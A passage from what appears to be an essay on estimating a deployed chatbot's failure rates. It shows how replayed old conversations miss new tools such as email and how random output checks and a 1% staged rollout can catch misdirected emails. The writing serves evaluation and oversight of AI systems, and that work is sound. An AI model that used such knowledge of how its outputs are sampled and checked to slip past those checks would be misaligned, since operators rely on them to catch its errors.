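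The other serious objection is that old inputs can't represent new tools and uses. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and reweight the results, but acknowledge that this would fail if old conversations don't bring out the new behaviour. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* identifies a similar weakness in forecasts from risky queries.

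Suppose the service that sends 10 million replies a day lets its chatbot send email. The old model couldn't do this, so old conversations contain few or no requests for it, and replaying them gives a forecast of zero misdirected emails. After launch, 2% of replies send an email and 1 in 1,000 of those emails goes to the wrong person, which makes 200 misdirected emails a day.

A developer can write artificial requests for the new tool, and these may show how the model misuses it. But the developer still has to guess what people will use the tool for and how often. Simulated customers in the agent studies were too polite and cooperative, so artificial emails might well be simpler than real ones.

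It's safer to treat the tool as a new service with an unknown failure rate. A general random sample of 50,000 replies would include only about 1,000 emails and have a 55% chance of catching at least one misdirected email each day. Checking 37,000 of the 200,000 daily emails would catch about 30 misdirected ones. If the operator checked that many and found none, it could rule out a rate above about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

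The operator could also give the tool to 1% of users first. Those users would send about 2,000 emails a day, few enough to check every one. About 2 emails a day would go to the wrong person, compared with 200 if everyone had the tool. After a few weeks, the operator would have tens of thousands of real email requests to replay through the next model.
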